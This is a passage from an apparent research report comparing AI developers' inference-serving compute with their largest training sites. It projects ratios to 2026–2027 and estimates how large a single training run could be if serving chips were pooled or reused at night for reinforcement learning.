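SpaceX's accounts provide some support for the assumption that 20% of SpaceXAI's capacity served users. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX's filing divides "infrastructure and cloud computing" costs between R&D and cost of revenue, the cost of providing services to customers. In 2025 these costs rose by $1.44 billion for R&D and $412 million for cost of revenue, so cost of revenue accounted for 22% of the increase. This is weak evidence because the figures exclude GPU depreciation and include costs from the social network X.

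Colossus 1 was almost exactly the same size as the first group at Colossus 2, so it doesn't matter which one counts as the largest cluster. If SpaceXAI could link the two, its ratio would be 0.2.

### Upper limits for Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon don't disclose how much of their capacity serves users, so treating every running chip as part of the serving fleet gives only an upper limit. Microsoft had about 2.4 million H100e running, or 6.2 times the capacity of Fairwater Atlanta. OpenAI used about 0.75 million of these for research, and removing them lowers the limit to 4.3. Also removing the chips that served OpenAI's users, which would otherwise be counted for both companies, lowers it to 2.3. The remainder still includes chips that Microsoft's other customers use to train models.

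If 70% of Amazon's 2.5 million H100e are running, the limit is 3.7 times the capacity of New Carlisle. It could be as high as 5.3 times, because Epoch AI is not sure whether its Trainium figures count chips sold or chips already deployed. Both ratios compare Amazon's chips with a site that Anthropic uses.

These limits are loose. Google has 3.4 million H100e running and 210,000 at New Albany, so the same calculation gives a ratio of 16, about four times DeepMind's single-site ratio. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says it is "quite unclear" whether the large cloud companies use more of their chips for cloud customers, their own AI laboratories or AI features in their products.

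### Chips that count twice

If a developer serves users from its largest site, some chips count in both the fleet and the cluster. The ratio itself is still correct as a comparison of sizes, but it no longer shows how many chips the developer would have if it combined the two. If d is the fraction of the largest site that serves users, then:

(fleet and site combined) ÷ site = ratio + 1 − d

The share of the largest site that serves users matters most for Anthropic, whose ratio is about 1. Its serving fleet and New Carlisle combined would be 2.0 times the size of New Carlisle if none of the site served users, 1.4 times if 60% did, and 1.0 times if all of it did, because the fleet and the site would then be almost the same chips.

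Anthropic's serving fleet probably overlapped heavily with its largest cluster. Albergotti reported that most of the million Trainium2 chips in Project Rainier, Amazon's group of sites for Anthropic, were running inference in October 2025. The whole project had about 0.66 million H100e, so at least 0.33 million were serving users, which is more than two-thirds of Anthropic's estimated serving fleet in December. About half of the project's chips were at New Carlisle. Unless Anthropic did most of its serving from the other sites, more than half of New Carlisle was serving users.

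Anthropic's ratio also depends on the time of day, because some of these chips switched to training in the evening. If 0.1 million H100e switched, for example, the ratio would fall from 1.0 to 0.8.

Overlap changes the ratio less for OpenAI. OpenAI's combined pool would be 3.2 times the size of Fairwater Atlanta if none of the site served users, and 2.7 times if half of it did.

### Counting research capacity as well

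A developer could also stop its experiments and use all of its capacity for one run. The next table compares both each developer's serving fleet and its total capacity with its largest site.

| Developer | Site | Serving fleet ÷ site | Total capacity ÷ site | Approximate 90% range for total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fairwater Atlanta | 2.2 | 4.5 | 2.9–7.0 |
| Anthropic | New Carlisle | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5–4.1 |
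| Google DeepMind | Columbus area | 1.8 | 3.6 | 1.8–7.3 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Temple | 0.9 | 5.9 | 2.9–12 |
| SpaceXAI | Colossus 2 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.0–2.5 |

The ratios for total capacity are more reliable because they don't require an estimate of the serving share, and no chip can count twice. By the central estimates, all five developers had at least twice as much total capacity as their largest site.

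Much of the capacity outside the largest sites was not used to serve users. OpenAI's R&D compute and its serving fleet were about the same size, each about 2.2 times the size of Fairwater Atlanta. Meta Superintelligence Labs had nearly six times the capacity of the Temple site, but few of those chips were serving users. The largest site's capacity understates how large a training run Meta or SpaceXAI could do, mainly because it excludes their other research chips.

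### How the ratio changes over time

OpenAI's capacity has grown about fourfold a year, while the record for the largest site has grown about 3.3-fold. If both rates continued and OpenAI kept using the same share of its capacity for serving, the ratio of its serving fleet to the record site would grow by about 21% a year and double in about three and a half years.

The difference between the rates is too small to be reliable, though. Epoch AI's range for growth in the largest site is 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. OpenAI's ratio to the largest site would rise by 74% a year at the low end of that range and fall by 22% a year at the high end.

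The ratio of OpenAI's serving fleet to its largest site hardly changed in 2025. At the end of 2024, OpenAI had about 0.38 million H100e, of which 26% to 35% served users, and its largest known site, Goodyear, had 58,000 H100e. The ratio was therefore 1.7 to 2.3, compared with 2.2 a year later. The serving fleet grew six- to ninefold over the year, because both total capacity and the share serving users rose, but the largest site also grew almost sevenfold.

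The ratio moved much more within the year, because a fleet grows fairly steadily as chips arrive, while the largest site grows in jumps when new buildings open. In early October 2025, OpenAI had perhaps 0.63 million H100e serving users, assuming steady growth and a serving share of 50%. Its largest site was still Goodyear, so the ratio was about 3.0. When Fairwater Atlanta opened in the middle of the month, the ratio fell to 1.6, and by the end of December it had risen to 2.2. A trend based on two dates can therefore be misleading.

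Anthropic's ratio has probably risen in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's capacity has grown more slowly than its spending but has probably doubled since the end of 2025, while New Carlisle has grown 1.7-fold.

### A projection for the end of 2026

The figures below are projections and are less certain than those for 2025. They use the 2025 serving shares, except for Anthropic's, which rises to 45%. The last column shows which assumption changes the result most when each is varied alone.

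| Developer | Serving fleet (H100e) | Largest site (H100e) | Projected ratio | Most important assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.8 million | Abilene, 1,019,000 | 2.7 | Total capacity of 4.3–7 million: 2.1–3.4 |
| Anthropic | 1.1 million | New Carlisle, 818,000 | 1.4 | Serving share of 25–70%: 0.8–2.1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.4 million | New Albany, 330,000 | 7.1 | Linked sites: 3.7 for three, 0.9 for all 17 |
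| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.45 million | Prometheus, 770,000 | 0.6 | Serving share of 5–40%: 0.2–1.6 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.2 million | Its part of Colossus 2, about 1 million | 0.2 | Serving share of 10–40%: 0.1–0.4 |

The central estimate for OpenAI uses a total of 5.6 million H100e, based on its planned spending. The choice of largest cluster affects the ratio almost as much as the total does. If Abilene's last two buildings are not yet running, Fairwater Atlanta is the largest site and the ratio is 3.6. If OpenAI can use the linked Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin as one cluster of 1.2 million H100e, the ratio is 2.3.

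Anthropic's central projection assumes a total of 2.5 million H100e. If the outside forecasts of 5 to 6 GW are right, the ratio would be 2.4 to 2.9.

DeepMind's single-site ratio nearly doubles because the estimate assumes that DeepMind's capacity tripled while New Albany grew by little more than half. Google has added capacity at many medium-sized sites rather than one very large one. SpaceXAI now has nearly all of its remaining capacity at Colossus 2, so its ratio roughly equals its serving share.

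The ratios for OpenAI and Anthropic are likely to rise in 2027, because their fleets should keep growing while few larger sites open. Quartz reported that OpenAI, in a memo to investors, predicted Anthropic would have 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027. If Anthropic kept its 2025 efficiency and used 45% of that capacity for serving, its serving fleet would be about 3 million H100e. New Carlisle's next expansion is not due until early 2028, so the ratio would be between 3 and 4 unless Anthropic gained access to a larger site.

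Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an illustrative figure for OpenAI's own forecast of its power in 2027. At 1,200 H100e per megawatt, that would be 14 million H100e, of which about 7 million would serve users. If Abilene were still OpenAI's largest site, the ratio of the serving fleet to the largest cluster would be about 7. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that Fairwater Wisconsin would have about 890,000 H100e by February 2027. If OpenAI could link that site with Fairwater Atlanta and use all of both, the ratio would be about 4.

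## How large a single run the pooled fleet could support

If OpenAI had stopped serving users at the end of 2025 and trained one model on its entire serving fleet of 0.87 million H100e, the chips could have performed about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, or about 160 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Practical obstacles reduce this to between 7 and 110 times GPT-4's compute, with a middle estimate of about 40. On the middle estimate, OpenAI's largest site could support a larger run on its own than the pooled fleet could.

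### The ceiling

The ceiling comes from multiplying the number of chips by rated speed, utilization and time:

870,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.25 × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The 25% utilization is the midpoint of the 15% to 35% range that Epoch AI assumes for pretraining. It is also consistent with the 51% that Nvidia measured when training a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs. If that 51% is a share of the chips' 16-bit speed, as such figures usually are, it equals about 25% of their 8-bit speed. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training GPT-4.

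Epoch AI's comparison with GPT-4 gives nearly the same answer. Lee calculated that Fairwater Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month. Scaling that from the site's 388,000 H100e to 870,000, and from one month to three, gives 155 runs. Lee used the chips' 16-bit speeds, but the result is equivalent to 24% of their 8-bit speed. The match mainly confirms the arithmetic, since both calculations start from rated speeds.

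The ceiling is uncertain. It would be 2.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 15% utilization and 4.7 × 10²⁷ at 35%, and the estimate of the fleet's size could be off by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction. For the other developers, the same calculation gives ceilings of 145 times GPT-4's training compute for Google DeepMind, 88 for Anthropic, 27 for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 22 for SpaceXAI.

### Chips that OpenAI could not reassign

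OpenAI can generally decide how to use the chips it rents, but not the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's power figures probably exclude those Microsoft chips, in which case there is no need to subtract them from the figures.

If the power figures do include them, and they equal a quarter of OpenAI's own capacity (the high estimate), then its own capacity was 1.39 million H100e rather than 1.74 million. Half of that is a serving fleet of 0.70 million, 20% less than the central estimate. The deduction is larger for Anthropic, because about a quarter of its serving fleet handled requests that came through other companies' services.

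### Capacity needed to keep a minimum service

No developer has published the smallest fleet it could operate without losing its customers, so this is the least certain deduction. OpenAI's accounts suggest a middle value. Nearly half of its inference spending in 2025 went to serving free users, so suspending the free service would release about half of the fleet.

A full shutdown for 90 days would cost OpenAI about $5 billion in revenue, at the annual rate of $20 billion it had reached by December. Renting another 870,000 H100e for the same period at $1.70 an hour each would cost $3.2 billion, so renting would be cheaper if OpenAI could find that many chips at that price.

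OpenAI could also keep serving everyone and train only when demand is low, as Anthropic reportedly does with some of its chips at night. If half of the fleet were free for half of each day, training would get 25% of the fleet's time. At the other extreme, OpenAI could suspend the free service and use smaller models or tighter limits to halve the computing for paying users, which would free 75% of the fleet. Both figures are assumptions.

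There is some evidence that part-time chips can contribute to a run. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, simulated a day–night cycle at Google. They kept four groups of chips training all the time and added more groups intermittently, with the total amount of computing fixed. In one test, the extra groups doubled the system's capacity for half the work. Training took 75% as long as it did without them, exactly as expected if adding and removing chips caused no delay.

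With the usual method, in which every chip exchanges results at every step, the same extra chips saved no time. Copying the model to the new chips and exchanging results over longer distances offset the gain. The model in these tests had only 2 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for one a thousand times larger.

### Chips made only for inference

This deduction was close to zero at the end of 2025. OpenAI used mostly Nvidia GPUs, which can do both training and inference. Epoch AI assumes that the AMD, Amazon and Broadcom chips OpenAI had agreed to use did not reach a significant scale that year.

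Google's TPUs could also do both training and inference. According to Quartz (2026), a single chip handled both in every generation before the eighth. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat announced separate designs, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference, which Google planned to release later in 2026. The TPU 8i isn't strictly limited to inference, since Google Cloud describes both chips as supporting "the full AI lifecycle". It would probably be slower at training than its rated speed suggests, but there is no published figure for how much. That shortfall could become important for Google as TPU 8i chips make up more of its fleet.

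### Different kinds of chips in one run

Chips of different speeds can work on the same model, but the faster ones may have to wait for the slower ones. In OpenAI's mix of Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell chips, the faster Blackwells provided about 63% of the H100e. If the serving fleet had the same mix, a run that used only Blackwells would lose about 37% of the pool. The serving fleet may well have had a larger share of the older Hoppers, since OpenAI trains its frontier models on premium hardware. But in any mix of two generations, one provides at least half of the H100e, so a run that used only that generation would lose at most 50% of the pool.

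OpenAI could probably use both generations of chips in the same run. Douillard and colleagues trained a small model on two generations of TPU at once, with the slowest groups of chips running 18% behind the fastest and some extra variation added deliberately. The system did useful work 84% of the time when every group waited for the others and 100% when none did, but not waiting lowered the model's average score from 54.4 to 51.4 on text tests and from 37.6 to 25.7 on image tests. Adding a short grace period for slower groups kept the chips fully busy and raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0.

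Chips from different makers can also train a model together. Hu, Jia and colleagues trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on a mix of AMD and Nvidia chips at up to 98% of the speed of an all-Nvidia system (*Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, 2026). This is most relevant to Meta, which got about a fifth of its owned H100e from AMD. Two generations of Nvidia chips should be easier to combine, so 98% is a reasonable middle value for OpenAI, with 84% as a low one.

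Anthropic's fleet is harder to pool because it mixes Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and neither of these tests included Trainium. Trainium probably provided at least 0.33 million of its 0.48 million serving H100e, so a run on Trainium alone could use about two-thirds of the fleet's capacity. Nvidia GPUs provided about a quarter of the H100e Google owned. If DeepMind's serving fleet had the same mix, a run on TPUs alone would lose no more than that share.

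### Older chips

OpenAI's oldest chips were probably Nvidia A100s, the generation before Hopper. The company had only 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, enough to power at most 216,000 A100s at about 926 watts each, including each chip's share of other computing equipment. Each has about 0.32 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so together they would provide 68,000 H100e.

Leaving them out would remove 8% of the serving fleet if all of them were serving users, or 4% if half were. The true figure is probably lower, since some of OpenAI's capacity in 2023 was already H100s.

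### The largest block in one place

Most of OpenAI's chips were outside its largest site, Fairwater Atlanta. If the serving fleet was spread across sites in the same proportions as OpenAI's total capacity, about 22% of the fleet, or 0.19 million H100e, was in Atlanta. A training run using only those chips would be about half the size of one using the whole site.

A developer that cannot train across sites cannot use serving chips elsewhere to enlarge a single run. It could at most stop serving users at its largest site and train on the whole site, and a site-based estimate already assumes a run of that size.

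By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's four largest known sites together had about 58% as much capacity as OpenAI used, which would put 0.5 million H100e of the serving fleet there. The other 42% was at sites that Epoch AI's data doesn't associate with OpenAI. If those sites averaged 50,000 H100e, there were about 15 of them.

Location would cost Anthropic much less than OpenAI, because about half of Anthropic's serving fleet was probably at New Carlisle.

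### Training across sites

Research suggests that distance slows training only slightly if the links are good. Nvidia split 3,072 GPUs between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres apart, and kept over 96% of its single-site speed. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* calculates that a run across 23 sites, joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fiber, would take at most 5% longer than a run at one site. Douillard and colleagues needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth because their groups of chips exchange only part of the model at each step. Their models matched ones trained in the usual way, but the largest had only 9 billion parameters.

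Serving sites may not have the network links that a pooled training run needs. Answering a user's request takes little bandwidth between data centers, whereas Epoch AI's 23-site run needs 6 million gigabits a second between neighbouring sites. An ordinary 10-gigabit business connection could support training a model of only about 560 million parameters. The dedicated network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, so money is not the obstacle. But laying fiber across several states requires permits and time. OpenAI would also need Microsoft, Oracle and its other suppliers to cooperate, because they control the sites.

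A few large sites are therefore much easier to link than the whole fleet. In the middle case below, OpenAI can link its four largest known sites at 96% efficiency. The high case assumes it can link all of them at 95%.

### Hardware failures

In an ordinary training run, every chip has to be working at the same time. When one fails, all the others stop and restart from the last saved copy of the model. Larger runs have more frequent failures and take longer to restart.

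*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes how quickly this becomes a problem at Meta. With about 32,000 GPUs, training made progress 95% to 97% of the time. With about 100,000, the paper estimates a failure every 18 minutes, with each restart taking up to 10 minutes. Setting up the connections between chips took about 200 seconds with 98,000 GPUs, compared with 17 seconds with 16,000. Training would have made progress only 44% of the time. The paper's method raised this to 80% by letting the other chips continue training while the system rebuilt the group with the fault, which cut the interruption to 3 minutes.

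OpenAI's serving fleet was several times larger. At the company's average chip mix, its 0.87 million H100e is about 540,000 physical chips. At the failure rate Meta expected, a chip would fail every 3.3 minutes. A system that stops for 10 minutes after each failure would make no progress, and one that stops for 3 minutes would still spend most of its time waiting.

Douillard and colleagues address this by dividing the chips into groups that don't wait for one another. The table shows the share of chip time spent on useful work in their simulations.

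| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group, which cannot continue with fewer chips | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| One group, which can continue with fewer chips | 88% | 69% | 40% |
| 8 independent groups | 98% | 94% | 80% |
| 16 independent groups | 99% | 96% | 86% |

A system with eight groups loses about as much time as a single group with an eighth as many chips. The simulations assume that each chip fails once a year, which is over three times the rate that Salpekar and colleagues expected. But Google trained real models on only thousands of chips and simulated the failures of the rest. With this method, a run on OpenAI's fleet would lose about 2% to 6% of its time to failures, which could otherwise make the run impossible. The 25% utilization may already include some of this loss, because some published utilization figures count downtime.

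### The limit on useful batch size

Adding chips to a run eventually stops making it faster, even if the chips never fail and their links are perfect. In each training step, the model processes a batch of examples and the system calculates how to adjust the parameters. One step has to finish before the next can start, so the main way to use more chips is to give them a larger batch to share.

A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of the best adjustment because it averages over more examples. But the gain diminishes, since a batch four times as large only halves the random error. Beyond a point called the critical batch size, extra examples are mostly redundant.

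Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, use a formula for the cost of large batches that fits their experiments well:

tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)

The minimum is the amount of text needed to reach a given quality with small batches. Dividing the tokens needed by the batch size gives the number of steps.

| Batch size ÷ critical batch size | Tokens needed ÷ minimum | Steps needed ÷ minimum |
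|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.33 |

Suppose a developer increases the number of chips and the batch size together, so that each step takes the same time. Increasing the batch from half the critical size to three times the critical size requires six times as many chips but makes the run only 2.25 times as fast. Starting from the critical size, even an unlimited number of extra chips could at most halve the remaining time.

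Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training text and very little on the size of the model. Bergsma and colleagues found the same. In their results, the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens. Epoch AI extrapolates this to a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for a run on 2,000 trillion tokens.

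If a run at OpenAI's ceiling used 120 tokens per active parameter, the ratio used earlier for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, it would train a model with about 2.2 trillion active parameters on 260 trillion tokens. The square-root rule then gives a critical batch size of about 400 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives 140 million, but they define the critical size as the point where a run needs 20% more text, while the square-root rule uses 100%. Converting their figure to the 100% definition gives about 700 million, which is less than twice the square-root estimate. Both estimates, however, come from experiments on models hundreds of times smaller.

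Whether a run comes near this limit depends on how long each step takes. In Epoch AI's example, a step takes about 5 seconds, which allows 1.6 million steps in 90 days. The ceiling run would need batches of about 170 million tokens and 40% to 50% more text than with very small batches. At 20 seconds a step, the average that Salpekar and colleagues report, it would need batches of about 670 million tokens. That is well above the critical size, so most of the extra computing would be wasted. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, used batches of at most 63 million tokens.

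Batch size matters less for the comparison with a single site, because a run at that site would also need large batches. With 5-second steps, a run on all of Fairwater Atlanta would use 35% to 40% more text than the minimum. The limit therefore reduces the pooled fleet's advantage by less than 10%. If the time per step and the length of the run stay the same, the ratio of the batch size to the critical size grows only with the fourth root of the run's compute, so a run with 16 times the compute would double the ratio.

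The limit could be tighter because a run can't use its largest batches from the start. Merrill and colleagues found that the critical batch size starts small, grows rapidly and then levels off during training, according to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026). Reinforcement learning has a similar limit. In the experiments in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), batches of 2,048 and 4,096 prompts departed from the pattern that smaller batches followed.

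Once the batch can't grow, adding chips leaves each one with less work, and they spend more of their time moving data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, estimate that this starts to reduce utilization significantly when a three-month run exceeds about 10²⁸ FLOP, and that a run above about 10³¹ FLOP is impossible in that time with current technology. OpenAI's ceiling for the end of 2025 is a third of 10²⁸ FLOP, but its projected serving fleet for the end of 2026, 2.8 million H100e, would reach that level. The same fleet spread across many sites could lose utilization on smaller runs, because the estimates are for chips with the fast connections found within a data center.

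### Low, middle and high cases

The table applies the deductions to OpenAI's 0.87 million H100e at the end of 2025. Each percentage is the share left after one deduction. The table omits the batch-size limit, which affects both sides of the comparison almost equally.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips OpenAI can reassign | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Capacity freed from serving users | 25% | 50% | 75% |
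| Chips able to train | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After removing older chips | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| After losses from mixed hardware | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Chips at sites that can join the run | 22% | 58% | 100% |
| After losses from training across sites | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| After hardware failures | 96% | 98% | 97% |
| Share of the ceiling that remains | 4% | 26% | 69% |
| Size of the run (FLOP) | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 8.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 × 10²⁷ |
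| Compared with GPT-4 | 7 times | 41 times | 110 times |
| Compared with all of Fairwater Atlanta | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Compared with all of Abilene | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

In the low case, OpenAI trains at one site when demand is low. The site has only recent chips of similar speed, so there is no loss from older or mixed hardware. Over the same 90 days at 25% utilization, with a 2% loss from failures, Fairwater Atlanta could perform 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and Abilene just under 1 × 10²⁷. Abilene may be the fairer comparison, since OpenAI probably shares Fairwater Atlanta with Microsoft.

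In the middle case, most of the reduction comes from keeping half of the fleet for users and using only four sites, which together bring the run down to 29% of the ceiling. All the other deductions together remove about a tenth of what is left. If OpenAI could link every site but still kept half of the fleet for users, the pooled run would be almost exactly as large as one using all of Fairwater Atlanta.

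The low case combines several unfavourable assumptions, so it is unlikely to describe a determined effort. The high case requires OpenAI to connect perhaps twenty sites and disappoint most of its users for three months. Even then, the run would be less than twice as large as one at Fairwater Atlanta, although the fleet had 2.2 times as many H100e.

OpenAI would probably train on the chips freed from serving users together with its research chips. In the middle case, the four sites would provide about 0.24 million H100e of freed chips and 0.5 million H100e already used for research. The combined capacity would be 1.9 times that of Fairwater Atlanta, with two-thirds coming from the research chips.

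## Training work that serving chips already do

A developer can train on serving chips without shutting down its service. Demand falls at night, and at least two developers, Anthropic and DeepSeek, have used some of the freed chips for training or research. The spare hours are most useful for reinforcement learning, because generating rollouts is the same kind of work as answering users. Using these hours could make a large reinforcement learning run at OpenAI about 40% larger, while pretraining would gain much less.

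### Project Rainier's evening runs

The clearest known case is Project Rainier, where most of the Trainium2 chips were serving users in October 2025. Albergotti reported that Anthropic trained models on some of them in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when users sent more requests. The same chips therefore served users and trained models within a day, and Anthropic evidently found the training worthwhile despite the interruptions.

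Albergotti didn't report how many chips took part or what they trained. The chips could have been used for one large run, many small experiments or reinforcement learning. It is also unclear whether any run used chips in more than one of the project's three states (Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi).

Even the total number of chips is uncertain. Albergotti reported a million. Amazon said the project had nearly half a million and expected Claude to use more than a million by the end of 2025. SiliconANGLE placed nearly 500,000 chips in seven buildings on the Indiana campus, so Amazon's figure may cover only that campus. Albergotti's million may also have been the planned total. An Amazon engineer said the project's speed was 1,300 exaflops, or 1.3 × 10²¹ operations a second, but Albergotti called this speed "potential". It matches the rated 8-bit speed of a million Trainium2 chips.

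The project therefore had between 0.33 and 0.66 million H100e. If it had 0.33 million, the majority that served users could have been as small as 0.17 million H100e, half the minimum given earlier.

The possible size of a training run depends heavily on the missing numbers. As a rough example, if 10% of a million chips trained for ten hours a night, they would provide 660,000 H100e-hours a day, equivalent to 27,000 H100e running continuously. Training one model for 90 days at 25% utilization, they would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or five times GPT-4's training compute. With 40% of the chips, the run would be about as large as GPT-4.5's. If the project had only half a million chips, both runs would be half as large.

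### Daily demand cycles

How much capacity a developer can free at night depends on how far demand falls and how well the developer can pack the remaining requests onto fewer chips. DeepSeek has published the most direct figures, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces. DeepSeek uses all its servers for inference at the daytime peak and gives some of them to research and training at night. Over 24 hours in late February 2025, its two main models used 278 servers at the peak and 226.75 on average.

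Each server has eight H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H100s. The difference between the peak and the average is 51.25 servers, or about 9,800 H100e-hours a day (51.25 × 8 × 24). That is 18% of what the servers could have provided.

Records of user requests suggest larger swings. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a 24-hour record from Microsoft in which the busiest minute had 1.7 times the average number of requests. If the number of chips needed is proportional to requests, a fleet just large enough for that minute would be 41% idle on average over the day.

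But chips don't become idle as quickly as requests fall. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports on an AI agent platform with more than 10,000 GPUs. On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, while GPU utilization fell only from 74.8% to 61.4%. One likely reason is that a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory whether it is answering a few requests at once or many. Moving the remaining requests onto fewer chips would free more capacity than one would estimate from the utilization figures.

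The table applies these figures to OpenAI's serving fleet at the end of 2025, which could provide 20.9 million H100e-hours a day (870,000 × 24). The agent platform's figures are based on an assumed ten-hour night.

| Basis of the estimate | Share of fleet time freed | H100e-hours freed per day | Same capacity running all day (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent platform, GPU utilization | 7% | 1.6 million | 65,000 |
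| DeepSeek, servers in use | 18% | 3.8 million | 160,000 |
| Agent platform, requests | 34% | 7.2 million | 300,000 |
| Microsoft, requests | 41% | 8.6 million | 360,000 |

DeepSeek's 18% is the best guide because it reflects servers that were actually switched from serving to training. It is somewhat lower than the 25% assumed earlier for a developer that trains only when demand is low. OpenAI's share could be lower still if its users are spread over more time zones than DeepSeek's. Agents also make demand vary less over the day. On the platform that Zheng and colleagues studied, automatic triggers started 36% of tasks, and those tasks were spread more evenly over the day than the ones users started.

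### Why less capacity is idle than some studies suggest

Some measurements imply that serving chips are idle most of the time, but they come from small or lightly used systems. When Gao and colleagues replayed a day of real requests on eight GPUs running a small model, the chips used 18.9% of their computing capacity. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) reports that GPUs serving live requests in academic jobs were idle for 61% of their running time, compared with 12% to 13% for training and bulk inference.

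The largest developers have much less spare capacity, at least during the day. In November 2026, the analyst Nick Patience cited a survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Some of those limits come from the customer's plan rather than a shortage of chips, so the survey is only indirect evidence.

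Training also competes with other work for GPUs during quiet hours. *SageServe* (2025) describes a system, tested on Microsoft's workloads, that sends non-urgent jobs to GPUs with few live requests. A developer that sells discounted bulk processing can use its GPUs the same way at night and earn money from them.

### Switching between serving and training

Idle periods vary widely in length. *ModelLess* (2026) describes a test on little-used models in which the system released a GPU after 60 seconds without a request. This freed 47.8% of GPU time. Half of the idle periods lasted about a minute or less, but those longer than an hour accounted for 59% of the freed time, or 28% of all GPU time. The owner of a typical GPU took it back about 99 times a day.

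Short stretches are useful only if switching is fast. According to Gao and colleagues, returning a GPU from rollouts to serving normally takes tens of seconds because the system must reload the model and restart its software. That delay is negligible for a developer that switches once in the evening and once in the morning, but it is too long for sudden bursts of traffic. In three five-minute samples of the Microsoft data, the busiest second had 1.6 to 4.2 times as many requests as the average second.

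Gao and colleagues' system, ROSE, avoids this by keeping the software for both jobs ready on each GPU. It can load a 32-billion-parameter model in under 5 seconds. After that, the serving model and the rollout model share the GPU's memory, and rollouts run only when they won't delay users. If traffic jumps, the system immediately halves the memory available to rollouts and moves the interrupted attempts to other GPUs.

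A large pretraining run takes longer to restart. At Meta, restarting a run on about 100,000 GPUs could take up to 10 minutes, but that is only 2% of a ten-hour night. Limited chip time slows the run more than restarts do, since a run that would take 90 days on chips available around the clock takes 216 days at ten hours a day.

Anthropic's software for assigning work to different chips and clouds should make it easier to change what a chip is used for. Forlini reports that the company's prospectus calls the software a "proprietary orchestration layer" that took years of investment to build. It also helps Anthropic keep costs down and depend less on any one supplier. But assigning work to different chips is not the same as switching a chip between serving and training, and Project Rainier remains the best evidence that Anthropic switches chips this way.

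Chips also move from training to serving. DeepSeek moves servers from research back to serving users every morning. The rental of Colossus 1, where SpaceXAI had trained Grok, was a much larger and longer-lasting transfer. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic uses the site for inference, for which its mix of chip generations is much less of a handicap than it was for training.

### How reinforcement learning works

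Reinforcement learning repeats a cycle of four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at each of a set of tasks. An attempt, or rollout, might consist of writing a program, running it, reading the error messages and trying again.
2. A program or another model scores each attempt, for example by checking whether the code passes its tests.
3. The training system compares the scores and adjusts the model's parameters to make the better attempts more likely.
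4. The system sends the new parameters, or weights, to the chips that generate attempts, and the cycle starts again.

Only the third step resembles pretraining. The first is inference, and it takes most of the time. In tests by Gao and colleagues on models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, inference took over 70% of the total time.

Part of that 70% is waiting. At least three-quarters of the attempts finished within the first 30% of the generation phase, and many GPUs then sat idle until the slowest attempts were done. *TIDE* (2026) describes a system that uses this time by gathering the unfinished attempts on fewer GPUs, so that the others can start updating the model with the completed tasks. Here too, chips switch from inference to training, in this case within a single cycle.

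The amount of generation also varies from one cycle to the next. If every attempt at a task gets the same score, the model learns nothing from comparing them, so some methods keep generating until they have enough tasks with mixed scores. In one of Gao and colleagues' tests, this raised the number of attempts to as much as 5.7 times the planned number. A developer that reserves enough chips for the busiest cycles leaves many idle in the others, so borrowing serving chips for the peaks makes sense.

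### Why rollouts suit serving chips

Serving chips already have the software to generate text, and rollouts are much less urgent than users' requests. Gao and colleagues put the typical limits for a live service at 100 milliseconds before the first word and 50 milliseconds for each later word. A rollout can wait several seconds with little effect on the training run, since the slowest rollouts take minutes anyway.

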